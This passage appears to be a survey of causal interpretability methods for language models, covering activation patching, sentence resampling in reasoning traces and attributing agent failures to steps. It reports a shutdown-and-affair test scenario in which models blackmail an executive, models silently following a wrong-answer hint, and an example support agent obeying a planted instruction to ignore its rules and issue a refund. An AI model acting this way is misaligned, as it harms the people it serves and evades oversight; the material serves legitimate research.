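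The same kind of swap helps explain why these models fail on very long chains. In the first design, accuracy on relations 12 to 19 was 5.5% when the input was 30 tokens long. Replacing the answer position's state with one from the same pass on a 20-token version of the problem raised accuracy to 83.6%, though the relation tokens stayed the same, so the fault was largely in the running state. The models also rarely recover from errors, so small error rates add up. If each step had a 2% chance of going wrong and no error were ever corrected, 55% of 30-step chains would be correct at every step.

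These results strongly support a causal claim, because each swap is predicted to produce a specific new answer rather than just an error. But the researchers acknowledge that replacing a whole state can transfer more than the entity. The models are also tiny. On some arithmetic tasks, both designs solved long problems even when many of the true intermediate values were hard to find in their states.

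### Whether models use their latent thoughts

When a language model reasons in text, it turns its hidden state into a token at each step and takes that token as its next input. The Coconut method feeds back the hidden state vector instead. Another method, CODI, trains a model to produce a fixed number of such vectors by matching its hidden states to those of a version that writes out its reasoning. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, many researchers treat these "latent thoughts" as a scratchpad that the model consults.

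Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this for CODI, mainly with a three-layer transformer that produces six latent thoughts. The task was a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the running value by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With three inputs, the model has to compute $s_2$ on the way to the answer, $s_3$.

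They corrupted a run by doubling one input, again keeping the remainder after division by 50. They then patched every phase of the computation. For $n$ inputs there are $n + 9$ phases: the input positions, a marker that starts the thoughts, the six thoughts, a marker that ends them and the answer position. Patching each phase at four depths takes $4(n+9)$ runs per corrupted example, or 48 for three inputs.

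When they corrupted $x_2$, patching the start marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching the first thought restored about 80%, patching the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers, and patching the later thoughts restored none. When they corrupted $x_3$, no patch to the thoughts helped, but a patch at the answer position restored every answer. The thoughts therefore carry $s_2$, while the last input reaches the answer position by a separate route.

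Liang and Pan ran two further experiments whose results seem contradictory at first. In the first, they replaced the state with one from another problem that had the same $x_3$ but a different $s_2$, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. In the second, they blocked the answer position from reading all but one of the markers and thoughts.

| Position | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy when the answer position can read only this marker or thought |
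|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Swapping thought 5 almost never changes the answer, even though thought 5 alone is enough for 47% accuracy. The order of the updates can explain this, because a late swap leaves the earlier thoughts intact and the answer position can still read $s_2$ from them. An early swap also alters every thought that comes after it. Swapping the start marker does affect the answer, but the answer position gets almost nothing from the marker directly, so the swap must act through the thoughts that follow. Probes could read $s_2$ from all six thoughts with close to 100% accuracy.

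The model uses an intermediate value in two-step problems and usually does so in three-step ones. In problems with four or more steps, even chains of 31, only the last one or two intermediate values are readable. Giving the model more latent thoughts did not reliably change this.

The arithmetic allows such a shortcut because multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, which removes most of the information about earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way, so the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs. No multiplier loses information when 50 is replaced with a prime number such as 41. With that change, accuracy dropped sharply, and on long chains even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

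Evidence from larger models and more ordinary questions is less detailed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models with up to 4 billion parameters, setting one of six latent steps to zero at a time. For several models, this changed 10–20% or more of the answers to school mathematics problems, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to common-sense questions. The effect varied by step and was smaller in stronger models.

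They also measured how much zeroing one step changed the answer the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, a step mostly influenced the next one. Latent steps often influenced much later ones directly, so patching only neighbouring steps would miss part of their effect.

How often the answers change is only a rough guide to which steps the models use, because other steps may hold the same information and the models would not normally produce a vector of zeros as a thought.

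### Facts in state-space models

Mamba is a family of language models that replaces attention with a state that each layer updates token by token. Within a layer, the update has the form

$$h(t+1) = A(t)\,h(t) + B(t)\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C(t)\,h(t)$$

where the input helps to set $A$, $B$ and $C$. Since the rule is linear in the state, the product of the $A$ matrices gives the exact fate of a patch within that layer. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, write this product as $\bar A^{\sum \Delta(t)}$, where $\bar A$ is fixed after training and $\Delta(t)$ depends on each token. If $\Delta$ adds up to 20 over a stretch of text, a feature with $\bar A = 0.99$ keeps 82% of a patch, while one with $\bar A = 0.5$ keeps about a millionth.

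Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. They corrupted each prompt by swapping the subject, for example Michael Jordan for Pelé. They found the same two sites as in GPT models, an early one at the last subject token and a late one at the end of the prompt. They suggest that this pattern comes from reading text in order, whatever the architecture, since a model can't recognise the subject until the end of its name.

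The roles of the components were less distinct than in GPT. The outputs of the state-space step mattered only at the late site, much like attention. But unlike the MLPs in transformers, no component had strong effects at the early site alone.

Blocking information between two particular tokens is harder in Mamba than in a transformer, because Mamba mixes information from all earlier tokens into one state. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked what a token sends to *all* later tokens. Endy and colleagues found a way to block a single pair. The output at position $i$ can be written as a sum of contributions from every earlier position $j$, each with weight $C(i)\left(\prod A\right)B(j)$, and they set one such weight to zero.

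With this method, blocking information about the subject from reaching the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer in both Mamba and GPT-2. Removing only the slowest-decaying third of features did about as much damage as removing all of them, while removing the fastest-decaying third had little effect. This is expected from the product of the $A$ matrices, since only slowly decaying features can carry information about a subject across several tokens.

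The two studies seem to disagree about which layers use the words that express the relation. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking non-subject tokens reduced the probability of the answer most in the early middle layers, by up to half, whereas Endy and colleagues found that Mamba relies on relation words in later layers. Both could be right, because information may reach the intermediate tokens in earlier layers and the last token only in later ones.

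Endy and colleagues also found that cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, however low it had been before. They can't explain this result. It is hard to interpret as a simple loss of information, which is a reason to treat the method's late-layer results with caution.

### World models and models of the retina

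A learned world model predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. The swap test for looped transformers would suit such a model well. An experimenter would copy in the state from another situation, keep the action, and check whether the model predicts the right next situation for the new state. The knowledge graph is a simple environment with exact rules and a known entity at every step. For a model trained on video or robot data, the experimenter would first have to establish what its state represents, so success on artificial graphs is weak evidence about world models of realistic environments.

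Models of biological neurons raise a further problem, because their internal effects are supposed to match those in living tissue. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that predict how retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. These networks have three layers and are not recurrent, so time enters through the changing images they receive.

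The researchers used integrated gradients to calculate each hidden unit's contribution, which combines how strongly the image drives the unit with how strongly the unit drives the output. They grouped units that tend to contribute together into "modes". Different modes drove the ganglion cells at different moments, and the visual pattern a cell was sensitive to changed with the combination of active modes.

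*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) follows whole paths through a similar model of the mouse retina. A path's contribution is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged between a baseline image and the real one. This is the Jacobian product from the recurrence, restricted to a single path. With 16 channels in each of two hidden layers, every ganglion cell has 256 paths, and their contributions add up exactly to the change in its predicted firing rate.

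The effects of paths through the same model cell type often partly cancelled out, so the total for that cell type understated how much the individual paths contributed. In the cell examined most closely, inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the burst of firing. Three of the 256 paths were enough to reproduce the cell's momentary sensitivity to the image with a correlation of 0.95.

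That correlation compares part of the model with the whole model. For the same cell, the model's predicted firing rate correlated at 0.57 with the recorded rate. Earlier work gives some support to the internal parts of such models, because their hidden units resemble recordings from real interneurons that were not used to fit the models. But two cells can be active at the same times and still have different effects downstream.

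Neither study silenced or stimulated real interneurons to check the traced effects, and Melander and colleagues present their modes as hypotheses for experiments to test. Researchers could check the effects directly by silencing one type of interneuron in a living retina, showing the retina the same film as the model, and comparing the change in ganglion cell firing with the change caused by removing the matching channel from the model.

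## Which parts of a generated text fix the answer

When a language model writes an answer, each token it draws becomes part of its input for the next step. After a prompt $x$, the probability of a continuation $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is therefore

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each generated token depends on the tokens before it, so one early difference between two runs of the same prompt can change everything that follows. Researchers tracing a single prediction can take the preceding text as given, but to explain a generated answer, they also have to find which parts of the text made that answer likely.

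### How one token can decide the rest

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) analyzed GPT-3.5 responses token by token. At each position they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967.

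A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on multiple-choice exam questions, 27% on school mathematics and none on a coin-flip task. Some changes came at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer, such as an opening bracket. These percentages are rough because each task had 30 questions.

One reason models rarely recover is that they stay consistent with what they have already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time and then justified it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers presented the models' false supporting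 claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Many of these errors therefore came from justifying an answer already in the text, rather than from missing knowledge.

### Swapping states between true and false runs

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, applied activation patching to runs that split in this way. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, for each of 61 prompts. A prompt counted as "bifurcating" if at least two completions were correct and at least two were false, and 27 prompts (44.3%) met this criterion. According to the prompt-by-prompt counts, they include 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise, 8 of the 22 about invented people or events, and 4 of the 14 plain factual ones.

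Akarlar then swapped states between the true and false runs of eight bifurcating prompts. Each patch replaced the residual stream at the newest token, in one layer and at one generation step, and the model then continued the text. Each combination of layer and step had 24 trials, three per prompt.

| Intervention after the first generated token | Result | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| False state into a correct run, best layer (20) | 87.5% became false | 24 |
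| Correct state into a false run, best layer (24) | 33.3% became correct | 24 |
| Control: correct state from a different prompt into a false run | 12.5% became correct | 48 |
| Control: state from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% became correct | 24 |
| Control: no patch, prompt sampled again | 10.4% were correct | 48 |

Averaged over all layers, corruption succeeded in 68.5% of trials and correction in 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that false answers form an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. An attractor is a region of the state space that pulls nearby states back in, like the two stable values of the $\tanh$ rule. As evidence, Akarlar reports that patching layer 20 at four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%.

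The results are too noisy to support this firmly. Akarlar patched layer 20 after the first token in three separate sweeps and got correction rates of 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%. The corruption rate for the same patch was 87.5% in one sweep and 58.3% in another. The 87.5% is also the highest rate among 28 layers, and Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory. Comparing the 33.3% correction rate with the unpatched baseline gives $p = 0.025$, which is not adjusted for picking the best layer.

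All three controls concern correction. No matching test puts an unrelated state, or one from another correct run, into a correct run. Without intervention, the model answered these prompts correctly only 10.4% of the time, so a patch that merely disturbed a correct run could push the model back towards its usual answers, which are mostly not correct. That would produce an asymmetry even if false answers were not especially stable.

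### An attractor or an answer already given

A simpler explanation for the split is that the first sampled token already gives the answer. For the capital of Myanmar, correct runs begin with "Naypyidaw" and false ones with "Yangon". The two groups' predictions are identical before the first token and differ sharply after it, which is expected because their inputs now contain different names. The name is already in the text when the patch is applied, so the model can still attend to it when generating later tokens. This would explain why correction is difficult and why patching several steps might help. It doesn't explain why corruption is easier, since the correct name also stays in the text, but the model's usual preference for the false answer could explain that.

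This explanation fits factual prompts best. For "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," Akarlar's examples of a correct and a false continuation both begin with "it", so the first word can't distinguish them. In false-premise prompts like this one, the largest group among the 27, the commitment may build up over several words.

An experimenter could compare the two explanations by writing the first token by hand, without patching any hidden states, and counting the true and false endings. If choosing the token shifts the answer as much as the patch does, an attractor isn't needed to explain the shift. The attractor account gains support if runs with the same opening words still settle into separate groups that resist small patches. Akarlar acknowledges that the existing experiment measures the consequences of the first split, not its mechanism.

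### Resampling a sentence

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used sentences as the unit of analysis. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from the MATH dataset that it solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they did the following:

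1. Keep the text before $S_i$ and let the model write 100 continuations, each with its own replacement sentence $T_i$ and final answer.
2. Keep $S_i$ as well and let the model write another 100 continuations.
3. Discard continuations from the first batch in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, as judged by a model that compares sentence meanings.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers, $A'$ without the sentence and $A$ with it:

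$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

This estimates a total effect, because everything after the sentence can change. It takes a lot of compute, since the average trace had 144 sentences and testing them all requires about 14,500 continuations.

Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had the highest importance, above those that carry out calculations. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first it was heading for 20 because it counted four binary digits for each 6. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. This made the calculations that followed likely, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

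KL divergence measures how much the answers change, but not whether they improve. Suppose the correct answer keeps a probability of 50% while two wrong answers go from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The divergence is 0.42, although the model is no more likely to be right. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, therefore use a signed measure from reinforcement learning, called advantage. It is the probability of reaching a chosen answer with the step in place, minus the probability from the text before it:

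$$A(s_t,a_t) = P(\text{answer} \mid s_t, a_t) - P(\text{answer} \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the next step. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, or about 10 for the difference between two estimates. Reusing random draws could reduce this noise. Du and colleagues instead looked for lasting jumps, which let them pool neighbouring steps.

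When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of the steps it wrote changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. These important steps didn't stand out in the text. In one trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar one about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

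A step can have zero advantage and still be logically necessary. If a model will almost certainly work out a subexpression correctly, writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, though writing a wrong value might. A measure that compares the step with a different one can in principle detect that effect, but when the model almost always writes the same thing, there are few different steps to compare.

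### Sentences that come back

Resampling also underestimates the effect of a sentence if the model writes the same content again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content no longer reappeared, and called the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They used a test scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, they analysed 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

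Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001–0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. The categories had differed little on the original measure. Part of the new difference may come from selection, since a run in which no plan for blackmail reappears is unlikely to end in blackmail.

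The effect also depends on where the replacement text comes from. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail and sentences copied from other traces had little effect on average. Replacements the model generated in that context had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. An inserted sentence can be as unnatural as a patched hidden state, and the model may ignore or correct it.

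### Forcing an answer early

Another method, which takes less compute, stops the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence. The answer often settled in one step. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma's answer often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43–68%.

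When they altered 20% of the numbers before this point in gpt-oss-20b's traces, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the model had to answer immediately after the damaged early text, while the damaged later text followed an intact solution. The 95% figure is still strong evidence that the later text mattered little. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) similarly found that over 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH had almost no causal effect on its prediction, and that removing the lowest-scoring half of steps largely preserved performance across the models tested.

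Forcing answers and resampling can identify different sentences as decisive. A plan raises the resampled success rate because it makes the right calculation likely, but the forced answer improves only once the calculation is done. This explains why calculation sentences ranked highest when Bogdan and colleagues forced answers, and why that method missed sentence 13. An early commitment doesn't show that the written reasoning is false, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes about its own measure of when a preference among answers settles.

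### Blocking attention to a sentence

Resampling shows that a sentence matters but gives only limited detail about which later sentences depend on it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept the trace fixed and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the block, and averaged it over the tokens in each later sentence.

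They describe this as a direct effect. It excludes effects that pass through changes in the wording of intermediate sentences, but it can still include effects that pass through those sentences' hidden states, which the block also changes. In the binary-digits trace, the method linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 with the later sentence that points out the conflict with 19, and with the final explanation that leading zeros don't count.

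Blocking a whole sentence puts the model in an unusual situation, because it normally has access to all of its own text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) scores the effects on later reasoning and on the answer tokens separately before combining them, and notes that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate answer. In its experiments, the model also writes a new continuation with the block still in place, which brings back the effects that pass through changed wording.

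### Masking earlier text only at chosen points

Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC), which Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, introduced, makes a narrower intervention:

1. Generate one trace and divide it into chunks of 16 tokens.
2. Choose eight "pivots", positions where the next token is uncertain or the model's predictions are shifting.
3. At one pivot, block attention to one earlier chunk. Leave the text and all other positions unchanged.
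4. Measure how the log-probabilities of the next token change, and keep the part of this change that lies along the trace's overall direction.
5. Repeat for every pivot and chunk, and add up the results.

For chunk $i$ and pivot $\tau_k$, the directional effect and the total score are

$$\delta_{k,i} = \big(s_{\tau_k} - s_{\tau_k}^{(-i,k)}\big)^\top g, \qquad \text{DRTC}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} u_k\, w_{k,i}\, \delta_{k,i}$$

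where $s_{\tau_k}$ holds the log-probabilities at the pivot, and $s_{\tau_k}^{(-i,k)}$ the values with the chunk blocked. The vector $g$ has length one and points from the log-probabilities at the first pivot to those at the last. The weight $u_k$ is larger for more uncertain pivots, and $w_{k,i}$ is smaller when the block hardly weakens the model's top choice. Chang rescales $\delta_{k,i}$ within each pivot before adding. A positive score means that the chunk pushed the predictions in the direction the trace took.

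The pivot may still get the chunk's information from other positions that received it earlier, so the score can miss part of the chunk's contribution. The direction $g$ compares predictions at two different places in the text, so it may also partly reflect which words fit at each place.

Chang tested four reasoning models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 24 mathematics problems. The top 5% of chunks accounted for 23–28% of the total score. In all four models, blocking spans that the method had linked to a pivot had a larger effect than blocking random spans of the same length, though the gap was small in one. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, blocking the linked spans had the larger effect on 355 of 500 MATH problems.

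The ranking depends considerably on the number of pivots. With four pivots instead of eight, its rank correlation with the original was only 0.34. The method takes only about 12 seconds per trace for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### How far the methods agree

| Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and blocking attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Resampling and blocking attention, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
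| Resampling and the attention a sentence receives from selected heads | 0.22 |
| DRTC and gradient times input | 0.53 |
| DRTC and smooth masking of chunks | 0.45 |
| DRTC and removing a chunk | 0.30 |
| DRTC and activation patching | 0.04 |

Resampling and blocking attention were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, so they detect something in common. The correlation is higher for nearby sentences, where there are fewer indirect routes to make the two measures differ. Sampling noise lowers the correlation, but 0.20 is still too low for one method to replace the other. The selected heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences, especially plans and reconsiderations, which also score highly under resampling. This agreement is better evidence about kinds of sentence than about individual sentences, and a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives.

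Chang did not compare DRTC with resampling. High-scoring chunks often set a strategy or state a key constraint, which is similar to the resampling result. But in three of the worked examples, the second-highest score belongs to an opening such as "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem", which is unlikely to determine the answer.

### Why an effect on the next tokens may not reach the answer

A large change in next-token probabilities can be irrelevant to the answer. If removing a sentence changes the probabilities of "so" and "thus" from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the KL divergence is 1.76, but the argument continues as before. A change in content can also disappear if the model later corrects an error or restates the missing idea. Measures that keep the text fixed can't detect such repairs.

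Small changes can also add up. Suppose a sentence lowers the chance of reconsidering from 5% to 1% at each of 30 later points. The divergence at each point is only 0.04, but the chance of reconsidering at least once falls from 79% to 26%. If the model needs to reconsider to find its mistake, the sentence has a large effect on the answer.

Researchers still use next-token measures because sampling noise can hide real effects. For example, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) hold a response fixed, change the prompt and measure how the prediction at each token shifts. This can locate the influence of a suggestion that the response never mentions, but researchers need continuations or changed final answers to show how much that influence affects the outcome. Chang ran a partial check by altering high-scoring chunks and measuring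 the probability of the correct answer with the rest of the text fixed. In the best setting, this lowered the probability more than altering random chunks from similar positions did in 74% of 19 stable examples. Chang left for future work the question of whether the final answer itself changes.

Macar and colleagues showed how small influences can accumulate. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The text is the mediator here, as aspirin was in Pearl's drug example, because the hint is gone but the sentences it influenced remain. As they copied more sentences, the share of hinted answers rose, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. Part of this rise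 would occur with any trace that ends in the same answer, so comparing these traces with unhinted ones would better estimate the hint's own effect. Across the traces, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint, which suggests that the hint worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

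## Finding the step that decided an agent's outcome

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database or making a payment. When it fails, its developer has a log of everything it did and wants to know which step to fix. Researchers have tried to find that step by resampling each step, by replacing each step with a corrected one, and by having another model read the log.

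### An agent run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a chain in which each state leads to an action and a tool result, with an outcome score at the end:

$$s_1 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to s_2 \to a_2 \to o_2 \to \cdots \to s_n \to a_n \to o_n \to y$$

The state $s_k$ is the history the agent can read at step $k$, including its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The model samples action $a_k$ given that state, and the tool returns the result $o_k$. When the run ends, a function supplied by the developer gives the outcome a score $y$ between 0 and 1.

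Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent then does four things:

1. It looks up the order.
2. It decides to give the refund.
3. It calls the refund tool.
4. It writes a polite confirmation.

The money leaves the account at step 3, but that call only carries out the decision from step 2.

### Drawing one step again

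Causal Agent Replay offers five interventions at a chosen step:

- draw the action again from the same model in the same state
- force a particular action, such as refusing the refund
- replace the tool's result, for example with an order that doesn't qualify
- edit the history, for example by deleting the planted instruction
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

After any of these interventions, the agent makes all its later choices again. The first intervention changes only the random draw, and is the agent equivalent of resampling a sentence. To explain a failure, the software keeps the logged actions before step $k$, resamples step $k$, lets the agent finish, and repeats this $K$ times. The effect of the step is the difference between the logged outcome and the share of new runs that end badly.

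Suppose the agent decides to refund in 30% of draws, always carries out its decision, and makes that decision independently of how it looked up the order. With $y = 1$ for a wrongly issued refund, the expected results are:

| Redrawn step | Runs that end in a wrong refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
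| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup is irrelevant, but it shows as large an effect as the decision because the agent has to decide again after the new lookup, and 70% of the time it decides differently. Any step before the decision would show the same effect.

Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. In this example, it is step 2, the last step at which choosing again can make the run succeed.

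Each proportion has a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that remains usable when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. Each difference has a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed outcomes. If 6 of 20 new runs end badly, the 95% Wilson interval goes from 15% to 52%. If all 20 end badly, it goes from 84% to 100%, which is still consistent with redrawing the step preventing a bad ending in up to 16% of runs.

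The chosen step can therefore depend on the number of runs. Suppose the agent backs out at the refund call 2% of the time. In 20 runs this will probably never happen, so the rule picks the decision. In 1,000 runs it will happen about 20 times, which is enough to rule out an effect of zero. The rule then picks the refund call, even though the decision's effect is about 35 times larger. Setting a minimum effect size in advance would prevent this.

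Scoring errors can cause the same problem. If a model judges the outcomes and wrongly passes 5% of bad runs, even the final confirmation appears to have an effect of 0.05. Shah recommends scoring outcomes with fixed rules where possible.

Replay also depends on restoring the state exactly and knowing how reliably the model repeats its outputs. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where they should always choose the most probable token, because rounding errors vary with how the provider batches requests. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the log. Shah found that replay was exact with a local model that handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed. The measured effect is still a total effect that includes chance in later steps. Shah leaves using shared random draws to isolate a step's direct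 effect for future work.

### Dividing responsibility between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund goes through only if the agent misreads the refund policy at step A and then skips a required approval at step B. Both steps went wrong in the logged run. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their logged actions and the agent redraws the rest:

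$$v(\varnothing) = 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09, \qquad v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = 0.3, \qquad v(\{A,B\}) = 1$$

A Shapley value is a step's average contribution over every order in which the steps could join the set. If A joins first, it raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. If it joins second, it raises it from 0.3 to 1. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = \tfrac12(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455$$

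By symmetry, $\phi_B$ is also 0.455. The two values add up to 0.91, the drop in the probability of failure from 1 in the logged run to 0.09 in a run with both steps redrawn. A third step with no influence on the outcome would get zero.

Single-step effects don't add up in this way. Redrawing either step while the other keeps its bad action lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects sum to 1.4, well above 0.91. If the other step is already free to vary, each effect is only 0.21 and the sum is 0.42.

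Causal Agent Replay's single-step method produces a third result, because redrawing A also requires redrawing B. A's effect is 0.91 and B's is 0.7. The latest-step rule picks B, although the two mistakes contributed equally.

Shah tested the Shapley method on a synthetic three-step model of this kind. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and nearly zero to the irrelevant third. The estimates total 0.909, which implies an error of about 0.02 on the third step.

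An exact calculation covers every possible subset of steps, over a million for a 20-step run. Shah instead samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. When a subset comes up again, the software estimates its failure probability from new runs, because reusing the old estimate would hide the sampling error and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Real runs raise a further difficulty because later steps depend on earlier ones. To compute $v(S)$ for the original refund example, the software would sometimes have to keep the logged refund call while redrawing the decision before it. If the new decision were to refuse the refund, the agent would still issue it. This combination resembles a patched network state that no natural input produces, and it is unclear how the resulting probability relates to the agent's normal behaviour.

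### Replacing a step with a corrected one

A developer may care more about whether a better choice would have made the run succeed than about whether the agent would have chosen differently. The decisive error is then the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. In the example with two mistakes, correcting A is enough, so this definition selects A, while the latest-step rule selects B.

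Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used this definition to label failed runs from multi-agent systems. An analyser model reads the log, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, which shouldn't give the solution away, and the system continues from there. The search stops at the first correction that leads to success. Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in successful runs and kept those that caused a failure. They used the over 2,000 labelled runs from both procedures to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find errors from the log alone.

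The published procedure checks each correction with a single new run, so chance can produce a wrong label. In the refund example, a pointless correction to the lookup would appear to fix the run 70% of the time because the agent decides again afterwards, and the search would then stop at step 1. Redrawing the step without correcting it, as Causal Agent Replay does, would provide a baseline for comparison.

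*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model write three small corrections for each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections changes the outcome to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | 488 | 41.2% |
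| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web search | 146 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web search | 335 | 44.5% |

According to the main text, Bonagiri and colleagues tested only the programming repairs by running them again, and used a model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed on the other three benchmarks. However, an appendix lists GSM8K among the tasks with real execution. After checking 30 repairs by hand on each of the two search benchmarks, they lowered the repair rates to 19.9% for SealQA Hard and 38.4% for MedBrowseComp.

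The model that writes the corrections also sees the correct answer and is instructed not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, from only 21.9%, and on MedBrowseComp by 6 points. On the mathematics and programming tasks, removing it made little difference or helped slightly. Many of the repairs on the search tasks may therefore depend on knowledge that the agent couldn't have had.

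A successful repair is also limited evidence of where the error was, much as a successful weight edit is little evidence of where a model stores a fact. On the programming tasks, a method that asks the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate. CausalFlow's advantage on these tasks is that it makes smaller changes, which are easier for a developer to interpret.

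### Asking a model to read the log

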